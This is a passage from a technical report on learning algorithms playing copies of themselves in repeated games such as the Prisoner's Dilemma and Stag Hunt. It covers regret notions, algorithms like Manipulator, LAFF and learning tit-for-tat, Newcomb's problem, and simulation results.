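The economists Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) independently reached a similar conclusion. They argued that ordinary regret ignores the opponent's reactions and that a corrected version is "not very useful either", because no strategy is guaranteed to make it vanish. The published article, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), states that the impossibility arises even if only one player is slightly responsive.

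### Copies that learn from their whole history

Whether a copy is flexible depends on the algorithm and the game. A Hedge copy with a constant learning rate is flexible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no history can delay its drift towards defection. A learner with a guarantee against flexible opponents will therefore learn to defect against the Hedge copy.

In Stag Hunt, the same copy is not flexible. With the payoffs used earlier, each round the learner hunts hare raises the copy's log-odds of hunting hare by 0.4*η*, while each round it hunts stag lowers them by 0.2*η*. If the copy starts at even odds and the learner hunts hare for 10,000 rounds, the learner must hunt stag for 20,000 rounds to bring the copy back to even odds. If it stops after a few thousand rounds, it will wrongly conclude that hunting stag is not worthwhile.

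The strategic experts algorithm is not flexible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a copy of it has cooperated for *n* rounds with a learner that plays tit-for-tat. The copy's average payoff is about 0.6 for cooperating and about 0.2 for defecting, which it has tried occasionally. If the learner now defects permanently, the copy keeps cooperating until its average for cooperation falls to 0.2, which takes about 2*n* more rounds. The learner earns nearly 1.0 per round during that time and about 0.2 afterwards. An opponent can therefore exploit the algorithm for longer if the algorithm has cooperated for longer. Because the algorithm is not flexible, its guarantee does not cover a match against its own copy.

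Loftin and Oliehoek propose limiting why opponents adapt rather than how fast. For example, a partner who is certain that the learner will play 1 has no reason to adopt a grim threat, because the simpler rule "always play 1" earns as much. They leave designing algorithms for such rational partners to future work. Liu and colleagues instead restrict memory by requiring that the influence of old moves fade.

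### Three demands on a learning algorithm

Powers and Shoham accept that no algorithm can do well against everyone, and ask for three things instead:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen class, the algorithm earns nearly as much as the best response would.
- Compatibility: against its own copy, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other Nash equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other.
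- Safety: against any opponent, it earns nearly its security value, the most it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In our table this is 0.2.

Compatibility is the rule for copies, but what it requires in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on which equilibria it refers to. The one-round game has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so two copies that earn 0.2 each would already be compatible. Compatibility favours cooperation only if it refers to equilibria of the repeated game.

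Their algorithm, Manipulator, aims for the better outcome. Its target class is opponents that react only to the last *k* rounds. It first explores while counting how the opponent responds to each recent history, and then chooses among three ways of playing:

1. If the opponent behaves like a member of the target class, Manipulator plays the best response to the pattern it has observed.
2. If its offer of a deal has succeeded, it keeps to the deal. The offer comes from a strategy called Godfather, which selects an outcome better than the security value for both players, plays its own part, and punishes the opponent until the opponent plays its part too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Godfather that selects mutual cooperation behaves like tit-for-tat.
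3. Otherwise it plays the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves.

Manipulator switches to the strategy that guarantees the security value if its average payoff drops below that value. Powers and Shoham prove that the algorithm meets all three demands after a training period, but this period grows exponentially with *k*. Two players with two actions each can produce four pairs of moves per round, so an opponent that remembers five rounds may respond differently to 4⁵ = 1,024 histories. The period is even longer if the opponent rarely takes some actions.

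In simulations of 200,000 rounds, Manipulator earned more in self-play than any other algorithm tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, plain Godfather had a higher average than Manipulator across all opponents. Powers and Shoham attribute this to Godfather's stubbornness, because it sends a clearer message by not exploring and waits longer for the opponent to give in.

Five years later, Chakraborty and Stone wrote in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) that they knew of only one algorithm that met all three demands against adaptive opponents in arbitrary repeated games. Powers, Shoham and a co-author had developed it as a successor to Manipulator.

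Manipulator cooperates with its copy because it uses Godfather, a strategy whose target outcome the designer chose in advance. Targeted optimality, the requirement closest to low policy regret, would not have produced this cooperation. It also creates a weakness, because an algorithm that always learns the best response will accept a bad deal from an opponent that refuses to offer a better one.

### Bullies

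Suppose an opponent defects at random in just under 60% of rounds, but defects for ten rounds whenever the learner defects. A learner that always cooperates earns slightly more than 0.24 per round, while the opponent earns nearly 0.84. A learner that always defects earns 0.2. The learner therefore does best by cooperating, and has no policy regret when it does.

Low policy regret thus gives no protection against a "bully", an opponent that commits to an unfair deal and punishes refusal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low external regret protects the learner because, by the counting proof, such a learner almost never cooperates. The opponent then gets little more than 0.2 per round and gains nothing by bullying, but the learner also misses every fair deal.

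DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, try to accept good deals and deter bullies at the same time. Their algorithm, LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), has a built-in definition of the fair outcome, which is the enforceable outcome that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In our table this is mutual cooperation, where each gains 0.4. An outcome is enforceable if a short punishment reduces a deviating player's payoff by more than the deviation gained. Defecting against a cooperator gains 0.4, and each round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so one round only cancels the gain and two rounds are enough to deter defection.

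LAFF works through six stages, starting with the most ambitious. It moves on when its average payoff falls clearly below the target, with an allowance for chance that shrinks over time. The targets below are for our table with a memory of ten rounds:

| Stage | What LAFF does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns the best response | 0.84 |
| 2 | Acts as a bully | 0.84 |
| 3 | Learns the best response | 0.6 |
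| 4 | Offers the fair outcome and punishes deviations | 0.6 |
| 5 | Learns the best response | 0.2 |
| 6 | Plays the strategy that guarantees its security value | None |

If LAFF earns clearly less than a fairness threshold during a best-response stage, it stops adapting to the opponent and plays as in stage 4. The last stage has a similar safeguard against opponents that earn more than their fair share.

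DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's shortfall is of order *T*^(2/3), up to logarithms, against three classes of opponent, each with its own benchmark. Against a fixed rule with a short memory, the benchmark is the best response. Against an opponent that itself learns a best response, it is the bully's payoff if the opponent accepts any deal, or the fair payoff if the opponent insists on fairness. Against an arbitrary opponent, it is only the security value. They also prove that a bully with a short memory cannot earn more than its fair payoff in the long run. The proofs require a short-memory opponent to have some chance of taking every action after every history, which excludes some opponents, including exact tit-for-tat.

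They also ran a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, with 200,000 rounds per match. The table gives results for four of them, averaged over the games and both player positions. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation.

| Algorithm | Against its own copy | Against a bully | The bully's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFF | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
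| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Manipulator | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Q-learning | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

LAFF earned the least of the four against the bully because it punished the bully. But the bully earned far less against LAFF than against the others, and less than a second copy of LAFF would have earned in its place. Among the eight algorithms, the best reply to LAFF was LAFF itself, though it beat the runner-up by only 0.01 or 0.02. This is a simulation result, not a theorem about copies. In three of the 11 games, LAFF's shortfall against some opponents grew linearly, possibly because its tests for when to change stage were hard to calibrate.

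The tournament had another stable pairing, in which one side uses the bully and the other uses Q-learning. Each side would prefer to be the bully, but two bullies average only 0.46. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that people would find it easier to agree on LAFF, since both sides then have the same role.

LAFF's regret guarantee does not make it fair. In its second stage, LAFF tries to bully the opponent, and this worked against Q-learning, where LAFF earned about 0.9 per round. Two copies of LAFF reach the fair outcome because the designers defined that outcome, included it in the schedule and added a punishment for departing from it. A fixed fairness threshold can also prevent cooperation with an opponent that has a different but reasonable standard of fairness.

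### Learning tit-for-tat

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) describe a "learning game" in which designers choose the algorithms that will play. Two algorithms are in a learning equilibrium if neither designer could gain by submitting a different one. Since many such equilibria exist, the designers should first agree on a welfare function, which measures how good an outcome is for everyone, and then build algorithms that maximise it and punish any counterpart that does not.

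Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, uses the sum of both players' payoffs as its welfare function. In our table the sum is 1.2 if both cooperate, 1.0 if one does and 0.4 if neither does. Cooperating raises the sum by 0.2 against a cooperator and by 0.6 against a defector, so it is the dominant action under this welfare function. Even Hedge would learn to cooperate if it received this sum as its payoff, by the same proof that shows it learns to defect when it receives its own payoff. But without punishment, any selfish opponent could exploit this version of Hedge.

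An earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proves that the construction works if each side can verify whether the other's moves come from the agreed algorithm. Play proceeds in blocks of increasing total length. After a block without deviations, the algorithm improves its estimate of the best joint policy and then follows that policy. After a block with a deviation, it learns and applies a punishment for one block and then gives the counterpart another chance. Under some technical conditions, two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and reach an outcome that no small change in policy would improve.

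Without verification, the algorithm has to infer whether its counterpart is cooperating from the counterpart's moves. It fits two models to those moves, one of a cooperative learner that maximises the sum of payoffs and one that can represent any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the algorithm announces a punishment and carries it out for one 20-round episode. Deciding how much evidence to require is hard because random exploration by an honest copy can look like defection.

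Clifton and Riché tested this with an "exploiter", which simulates the test and defects whenever it expects to escape detection. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. These are the average payoffs over 4,000 rounds, with learning tit-for-tat's own payoff first. The exploiter assumes that the test is lenient:

| Test used by learning tit-for-tat | Against a copy with the same test | Against the exploiter |
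|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Medium | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

With a strict test, learning tit-for-tat punishes the exploiter severely, but two copies earn less, presumably because they punish each other by mistake. A lenient test allows copies to cooperate but also allows the exploiter to take advantage. That advantage is temporary, since in longer runs every pairing of learning tit-for-tat with a copy or an exploiter converged to mutual cooperation. Against an ordinary selfish learner, the algorithm keeps punishing and both players do badly.

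The method also needs each player to know the other's payoffs. A player who could misreport its payoffs might shift the agreed outcome in its own favour, a problem that Clifton and Riché leave open.

### Whether to give up low regret

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) examine whether a designer whose algorithm has low swap regret would gain by switching to another. They compare each player's payoff with its Stackelberg value, the most the player could earn by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other player responds in its own best interest. Against an opponent with low swap regret, no algorithm can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

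Two low-swap-regret algorithms are therefore a stable choice only if both players earn their Stackelberg values. Every pair of these algorithms is stable if all the game's correlated equilibria give both players those values, and some pair is stable if at least one equilibrium does. The theorem excludes certain games with ties between actions. In almost all games where every Nash equilibrium requires players to randomize, no pair is stable, although zero-sum games are an important exception.

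In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result favours defection. The other player's best response to any commitment is to defect, so the best commitment is also to defect. This gives a Stackelberg value of 0.2, which is also what each player gets in the only correlated equilibrium. Two low-swap-regret algorithms are therefore a stable choice, and a designer who replaces one with a cooperative algorithm gains nothing unless the other designer changes too.

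In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who commits to stag leads the other to hunt stag, so the Stackelberg value is 1.0. Two low-swap-regret algorithms that hunt stag are stable, but two that settle on hare earn 0.5 each, and either designer could do better by submitting a program that always hunts stag.

Brown and colleagues also show how designers can select an outcome. Two algorithms follow an agreed schedule of moves, and each permanently switches to ordinary low-regret learning if the other violates the schedule too often. Both keep their regret guarantees against every opponent, including each other. But the schedule must be an equilibrium of the type those guarantees imply, and the only such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

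If the designers give up that requirement, the same construction can produce cooperation. One example is an algorithm that cooperates until the opponent has defected ten times and then runs Hedge, starting from even odds. The calculations are again our own. Two copies cooperate forever and earn 0.6 each per round. No opponent can earn more than 0.6*T* + 4 against this algorithm, because each of the ten tolerated defections gains at most 0.4 and Hedge then cooperates at most half the time. Against a constant defector, the algorithm loses 2 in the first ten rounds, plus whatever Hedge loses while learning.

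Over a long match, such a copy has no policy regret, because constant defection would soon have ended the cooperation. Its external regret is 0.4*T*, as it is for two tit-for-tat players. The algorithm calculates neither quantity while it cooperates.

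## Copies that make the same random choices

Two copies of Exp3 learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they share their random draws, even without a built-in rule for playing against a copy. If each copy has its own random draws, they learn to defect. Two copies of Hedge learn to defect in both cases.

Copies that use the same random numbers always make the same move, because they also run the same code. Policy regret counts an opponent's responses in later rounds, but it does not count this match within a round, because neither move causes the other. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a match gives a player a reason to cooperate.

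### Lewis's argument

The argument starts from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but people who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million.

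The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and a prisoner who declines it causes the other to receive $1,000,000. He turns Newcomb's problem into this one in four steps:

1. The player's choice must have no effect on the million. The prediction can therefore come before, during or after the choice.
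2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one.
3. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what the replica does.
4. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice serves as the prediction. A copy that makes the same random draws is a perfect replica in this sense.

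### The evidential and causal answers

Evidential decision theory values an action by the payoff a player should expect on learning that they have taken it. Against a copy that always matches the player's action, the expected payoff is 0.6 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, so the theory recommends cooperating.

Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. Suppose the player thinks the copy will cooperate with probability *q*. The player's move can't change *q*, so cooperating is worth 0.6*q* and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8*q*. Defecting is better by 0.2 + 0.2*q*, which is positive for every *q*.

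Lewis took the causal view that defecting is rational even if the players are certain to decide alike, because neither player's choice affects the other's. The usual objection is that people who reason this way end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the million is either already in the box or not, so the player never chooses between taking it and leaving it. On this view, comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers is unfair because their boxes held different amounts.

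The evidential answer is more persuasive for software. *Can you control the past?* argues that two deterministic programs with exactly the same inputs can each "control" the other's move without causing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the related idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control". A causal theorist can reply that the code and inputs already settle both moves, so neither program has anything to control.

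Under both theories, a designer who writes the code for both copies should make them cooperate. The designer's choice causes both moves, so code that cooperates earns each copy 0.6 and code that defects earns each 0.2. The theories differ only about what a player who is one of the copies should do.

### What Exp3 and Hedge learn

With payoff-only feedback, Exp3 receives 0.6 whenever it cooperates and 0.2 whenever it defects. It never receives 1.0 or 0, so its feedback is the same as it would get from two slot machines with fixed payouts. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) gives a regret bound of √(2*TK* ln *K*) for *K* actions, which is about 167 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. Each defection earns 0.4 less than cooperation would, so Exp3 defects at most about 416 times on average and cooperates in at least 95% of rounds. If the copies draw separately, the same bound and the counting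 proof limit each to at most about 833 cooperations, or 8% of rounds.

Hedge has full feedback, so it credits each action with what it would have earned against the copy's actual move. Defection's total therefore grows by 0.4 or 0.2 more than cooperation's in every round, just as it does with separate draws. Over 10,000 rounds, two matched Hedge copies again cooperate about 117 times and earn about 2,050 each, while two matched Exp3 copies, which lack the extra feedback, earn at least 5,830 each.

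The two algorithms are averaging over different sets of rounds. While the copies are still at even odds, the averages are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the rounds when the learner took this action (Exp3) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Payoff against the copy's moves in all rounds (Hedge) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Exp3 makes the evidential comparison between cooperating and defecting, and Hedge makes the causal one. In Hedge's comparison, defection leads by 0.4 in rounds when the copy cooperates and by 0.2 in rounds when it defects. These are the values of the causal margin, 0.2 + 0.2*q*, for a copy that is certain to cooperate (*q* = 1) or certain to defect (*q* = 0).

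### The independence assumption

Against an ordinary opponent, the two rows of the table would match on average. Exp3 divides the loss it observes by the probability of the action it took, and records zero for the other action. If it takes an action a quarter of the time, it multiplies each loss it observes from that action by four, to make up for the rounds when it took the other action. *Online Learning* describes this estimate as unbiased, meaning that its average over the learner's random draw is the true loss.

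That calculation averages over the learner's draw while holding the round's losses fixed. Sato and Ito state this condition. The opponent may know the algorithm and the history, but must fix the losses before knowing which action the learner will draw. A copy with its own draws meets the condition, because its draw contains no information about the learner's. Sharing draws violates the condition because the copy then defects in exactly the rounds when the learner defects. Exp3 therefore never observes what defection would earn against a cooperator.

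Hedge's guarantee also requires the two players to draw their moves independently. The proof bounds regret using the average payoff of Hedge's probabilities against the copy's actual moves, and this average equals Hedge's expected earnings only if the draws are independent. In a two-action game that pays 1 if the moves differ and 0 if they are the same, copies that make the same random choices earn nothing. But one of the two fixed actions would have differed from the copy's recorded moves in at least half of the *T* rounds, so external regret is at least *T*/2, whatever algorithm the copies run.

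### Scoring matched copies

If matched copies cooperate in every round, their external regret, calculated with the other copy's recorded moves held fixed, is 0.4*T*, the same as for two tit-for-tat players. The matched Exp3 copies above cooperate so often that their external regret is at least 3,830 after 10,000 rounds, close to the maximum of 4,000. Exp3 is known for low external regret, but here cooperation gives it both very high external regret and a higher payoff.

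The alternative is to include the copy's move in the payoff function. In their 2012 paper on policy regret, Arora, Dekel and Tewari let the loss in each round depend on the learner's current move and all its earlier ones. The payoff from playing *a* against a matching copy is then *u(a, a)*, which is 0.6 for cooperation and 0.2 for defection. This payoff does not depend on earlier moves, so by their definition the opponent is oblivious and external regret equals policy regret. Both are 0.4 times the number of defections.

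| How the copy enters the calculation | Regret if both always cooperate | Regret if both always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Its recorded moves stay fixed | 0.4*T* | 0 |
| It matches whichever action we are testing | 0 | 0.4*T* |

A third possibility follows from the earlier formula for policy regret, which gives the opponent's function only the learner's past moves. Suppose we replace one matched Exp3 player with a fixed action while the other keeps running its code. Their moves no longer match, and the remaining copy learns to defect. Over 10,000 rounds, constant defection would earn at most about 2,670 against it, and constant cooperation at most about 250. The matched players earned at least 5,830, so policy regret is −3,160 or lower. We therefore have to decide whether replacing the learner's move also replaces the copy's before we calculate either regret.

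### When the copy matches only some of the time

Suppose the copy makes the same move as the learner with probability *p*, whichever move that is. Cooperating earns 0.6*p* on average. Defecting earns 0.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.8*p*. Cooperation therefore earns more when 1.4*p* > 1, or *p* > 5/7 (about 71%).

| Chance of a match | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
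| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5/7 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Exp3 learns to cooperate when *p* is above the threshold, but it learns slowly if *p* is close to it. When *p* is 75%, the expected payoffs of the two actions differ by only 0.05, and the regret bound allows about 3,330 defections in 10,000 rounds. Hedge learns to defect at every value of *p*.

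Lewis derived a similar threshold for his payoffs. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the evidential and causal answers differ when the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* = 0.001 this is 50.05%, so a replica barely more reliable than chance can create a Newcomb problem. The threshold for our table is much higher because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the value of the other player's cooperation.

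The value of *p* is not constant when copies share only some of their random draws. Suppose two payoff-only learners share a fraction *s* of their draws, ignoring chance differences between their probabilities. When each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, separate draws also produce matching actions half the time, so *p* exceeds 5/7 if *s* exceeds 3/7. When both nearly always cooperate, a learner that defects on a separate draw almost certainly meets a cooperator and earns 1.0, so cooperation earns more than defection only if *s* exceeds 1/2. When both nearly always defect, cooperation earns more if *s* exceeds 1/3. If *s* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the copies tend towards a mixture of the two actions. Partial matches can also arise without shared code, for example between pricing algorithms whose price experiments are correlated.

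### Copies with the same probabilities but separate draws

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond directly to a learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows these probabilities but not which action the learner will randomly draw. The opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the learner's chance of taking only that box, and taking both boxes always adds 5. A learner that always takes only the opaque box earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

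Value-based learners estimate the value of each action from past rewards, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explore. Suppose such a learner explores less and less but never stops, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner can then settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action it takes is the best available given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

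In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only constant defection. If both players cooperate with probability *π*, defecting earns 0.2 + 0.2*π* more than cooperating. But each player's average payoff is 0.2 + 0.6*π* − 0.2*π*², which is highest when both always cooperate (*π* = 1). A learner can settle on this policy only if it stops exploring, because otherwise it keeps finding that defection would earn more.

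Copies that share their random draws avoid this problem. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary decision process if the predictor predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. Rewards then depend on the policy only through the action, so standard learners can find the best action. Against a copy with the same draws, the best action is to cooperate.

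Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a player must choose between two cities, and Death has gone to the city where he expects to find the player. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its preferred action except for a small amount of random exploration, so it never mixes evenly and cannot converge. Softmax learners choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated values, so they can reach an even mixture. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely fail to converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with a large penalty for losing, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions in longer and longer cycles.

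A learner can also cooperate in most rounds without its policy converging. One example is an epsilon-greedy learner that explores in 1% of rounds, estimates each action's value by its average payoff, and starts by cooperating against an opponent with the same policy. Cooperation averages about 0.6. Exploratory defections earn about 1.0, which gradually raises defection's average above 0.6, and the learner switches to defecting. The opponent's policy switches too, so defection now earns 0.2, and its average falls until the learner switches back. Each exploratory defection raises the average about as much as each deliberate one lowers it, so the two are about equally common, and the learner cooperates in about 98% of rounds. If it had started by defecting, its occasional attempts to cooperate would have earned almost nothing, and it would have kept defecting. The high rate of cooperation is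 consistent with the theorem, which limits only the policies a learner can settle on.

An agent that assigns values to whole policies can choose the best one directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is also Lewis's threshold for *r* = 0.1. However, the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

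### Repeating what has paid off

In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a player who faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats actions that were followed by high rewards. Psychologists call this rule the law of effect. Oesterheld argues that it leads to the choices of evidential decision theory. The average reward after an action estimates the expected payoff given that action, which is what evidential decision theory maximises. Exp3 playing a matched copy is an example of such a player.

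Albert and Heiner (2003), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, had earlier asked a similar question about evolution. Their model matches predictors at random with two types of player: those who take their own predictability into account, and so take one box, and those who ignore it. Bell and colleagues describe both lines of work as leading to the evidential choice. They explain that their own result differs because the learner in the earlier work assigns values to the thing it chooses, while theirs chooses a policy but assigns values to actions, and the reward after a single action does not show what would happen if the whole policy changed.

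One objection is that a habit can produce high payoffs without being rational. The learner's average payoff for cooperation comes from rounds when the copy also cooperated, and its average for defection comes from rounds when the copy also defected. A causal theorist will say that in each of those rounds, defecting would have earned more than cooperating. Oesterheld points out that nobody can test such counterfactual claims, and a matched learner never observes the payoff of 1.0. But the learner may know the payoff table, and then it can take that payoff into account without observing it.

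The argument also requires the copies to keep matching while they explore. If they share the random draws that normally determine their moves but explore separately, an exploratory defection usually meets a cooperating copy and earns 1.0. The law of effect then favours defection, even though the copies match in nearly every round.

How the rewards are calculated also matters. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines an agent that tries to maximise an overseer's score. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour. If the overseer sees only the action and must estimate the money from it, the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's behaviour. For example, a causal overseer who holds the copy's move fixed when scoring defection will train the agent to defect.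 Oesterheld's model leaves out purely logical dependence between copies because standard causal diagrams cannot represent it, but he expects the results to extend to it.

A more sophisticated learner could discover that its moves match its opponent's by predicting both. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, analyse Bayesian agents that do this. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates with an identical copy because it expects the copy to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof assumes that each agent's initial hypotheses include the true combination of agent and environment.

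*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that may be unable to work out every logical consequence of what they know, such as what their own code will do. These agents keep testing hypotheses that predict certain rewards, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. The paper proves a folk theorem for play between such agents, which allows many different outcomes, so this kind of learning does not by itself guarantee cooperation.

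## Simulations of learners playing their own copies

In simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm Follow-or-Explore learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat but usually defected against its own copy. Copies of another algorithm, S++, began cooperating with each other within 100 rounds. S++ has built-in cooperative strategies to choose from and a rule that keeps it searching while its payoff is low. For simpler learners, the outcome can depend on details such as the learning rate or the starting values.

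### Follow-or-Explore

Like the strategic experts algorithm, Follow-or-Explore follows one "expert" at a time over lengthening blocks of rounds. Poland and Hutter tested it on the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005). Each expert is a table that gives a move for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. There are 2⁴ = 16 such tables, including constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat (with a random first move).

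In block number *τ*, the algorithm does the following:

1. With probability *τ*^(−1/4), it picks an expert at random. Otherwise it picks the expert with the lowest estimated total loss, after adding random noise to the totals.
2. It follows that expert for the whole block.
3. It divides the block's loss by the probability of having picked that expert, as Exp3 does, and adds the result to the expert's total.

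The third step describes the faster of two versions, which Poland and Hutter used for most of their simulations. The original version learns only from the blocks in which it picks an expert at random.

Poland and Hutter prove that with *n* experts, the algorithm's average loss exceeds any expert's by at most a term of order *n*²*T*^(−1/10). This guarantee is weaker than low policy regret because it compares the algorithm with how an expert would have done in the algorithm's situation, including any damage from earlier moves.

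The guarantee is also vacuous at the length of the simulations. With 16 experts and 20,000 rounds, *n*²*T*^(−1/10) is about 95 before any constant factor, but the average loss cannot exceed 1. The proof uses blocks of length *τ*^(1/8), which would reach only three rounds by the end of such a game. To speed up learning, the simulations used blocks of length *τ*^0.24, which reach about seven rounds.

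In Poland and Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Poland and Hutter ran each match 10 times. Follow-or-Explore learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with two stricter versions of it, which open with defection and cooperate only after the other player has cooperated two or three times in a row. But when it played its own copy, the matches usually ended in mutual defection.

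Loftin and Oliehoek showed that a partner who can predict the learner can defeat trials of any length, but a copy of Follow-or-Explore makes no predictions. A simpler explanation, which is ours and not Poland and Hutter's, is that the copy, unlike tit-for-tat, does not reward cooperation early in the match. After any outcome, half of the 16 tables cooperate and half defect, so while the copy is still picking experts at random, it cooperates half the time on average, whatever the learner does. Constant defection then earns 2.5 per round and constant cooperation 1.5, so both copies begin with evidence in favour of defection.

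Copies did better in Stag Hunt, where they learned to hunt stag together in almost half the runs. Each player got 4 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got 0. Against a copy that picks at random, hunting hare earns 2.5 on average and hunting stag earns 2, so cooperation starts only 0.5 behind instead of 1.0. Once both players hunt stag, neither gains by switching. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate of cooperation precisely. The original version of the algorithm needed 100,000 rounds to reach the same average performance.

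### Bayesian agents in lockstep

Poland and Hutter also tested a Bayesian agent, which predicts the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has cooperated after each outcome. It looks up to eight rounds ahead and takes the move with the best expected total. It learned much faster than Follow-or-Explore and was cooperating with tit-for-tat after a few exploratory moves. But it never learned to cooperate with the version of tit-for-tat that requires three cooperations in a row, because it did not look far enough ahead to expect a gain from trying.

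Two identical Bayesian agents made the same move in every round, because neither chooses randomly. Poland and Hutter report that the agents therefore did not learn correctly. The agent estimates the probability of a reply as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times it has seen that reply in n observations. The players' moves never differed, so the agent's estimate for what follows a round with different moves stayed at 1/2. The agent also assumes that the opponent's next move does not depend on its own, so it could not exploit the fact that the two always matched.

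Giving the second agent a different look-ahead depth stopped the two from making identical moves, but they still did not learn to cooperate. Identical moves were therefore not the only cause of their failure.

### Eight algorithms with the same payoff table

In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) used the same payoffs as this report's examples. They ran eight algorithms against their own copies, with 50 trials each. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves, assuming for the third row that the two copies choose independently and cooperate equally often.

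| Algorithm | Average payoff per round | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 0.60 within 100 rounds | 0.40 |
| Fictitious play and model-based learning | 0.20 in under 100 rounds | 0 |
| Exp3 and four others | 0.40 to 0.45 for well over 100 rounds | 0.11 to 0.15 |

The other four are Satisficing, Sarsa, WoLF-PHC and M-Qubed. Two players who choose at random average 0.45, so this group had learned little after 100 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that these algorithms typically settle on cooperation or defection later, some after thousands of rounds.

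Exp3's slow start is consistent with the counting proof. Random play for 100 rounds produces an external regret of 15, which is below the bound used earlier for Exp3, about 17 for 100 rounds. That bound allows up to 83 cooperations, so 100 rounds are too few to test whether low external regret leads to defection.

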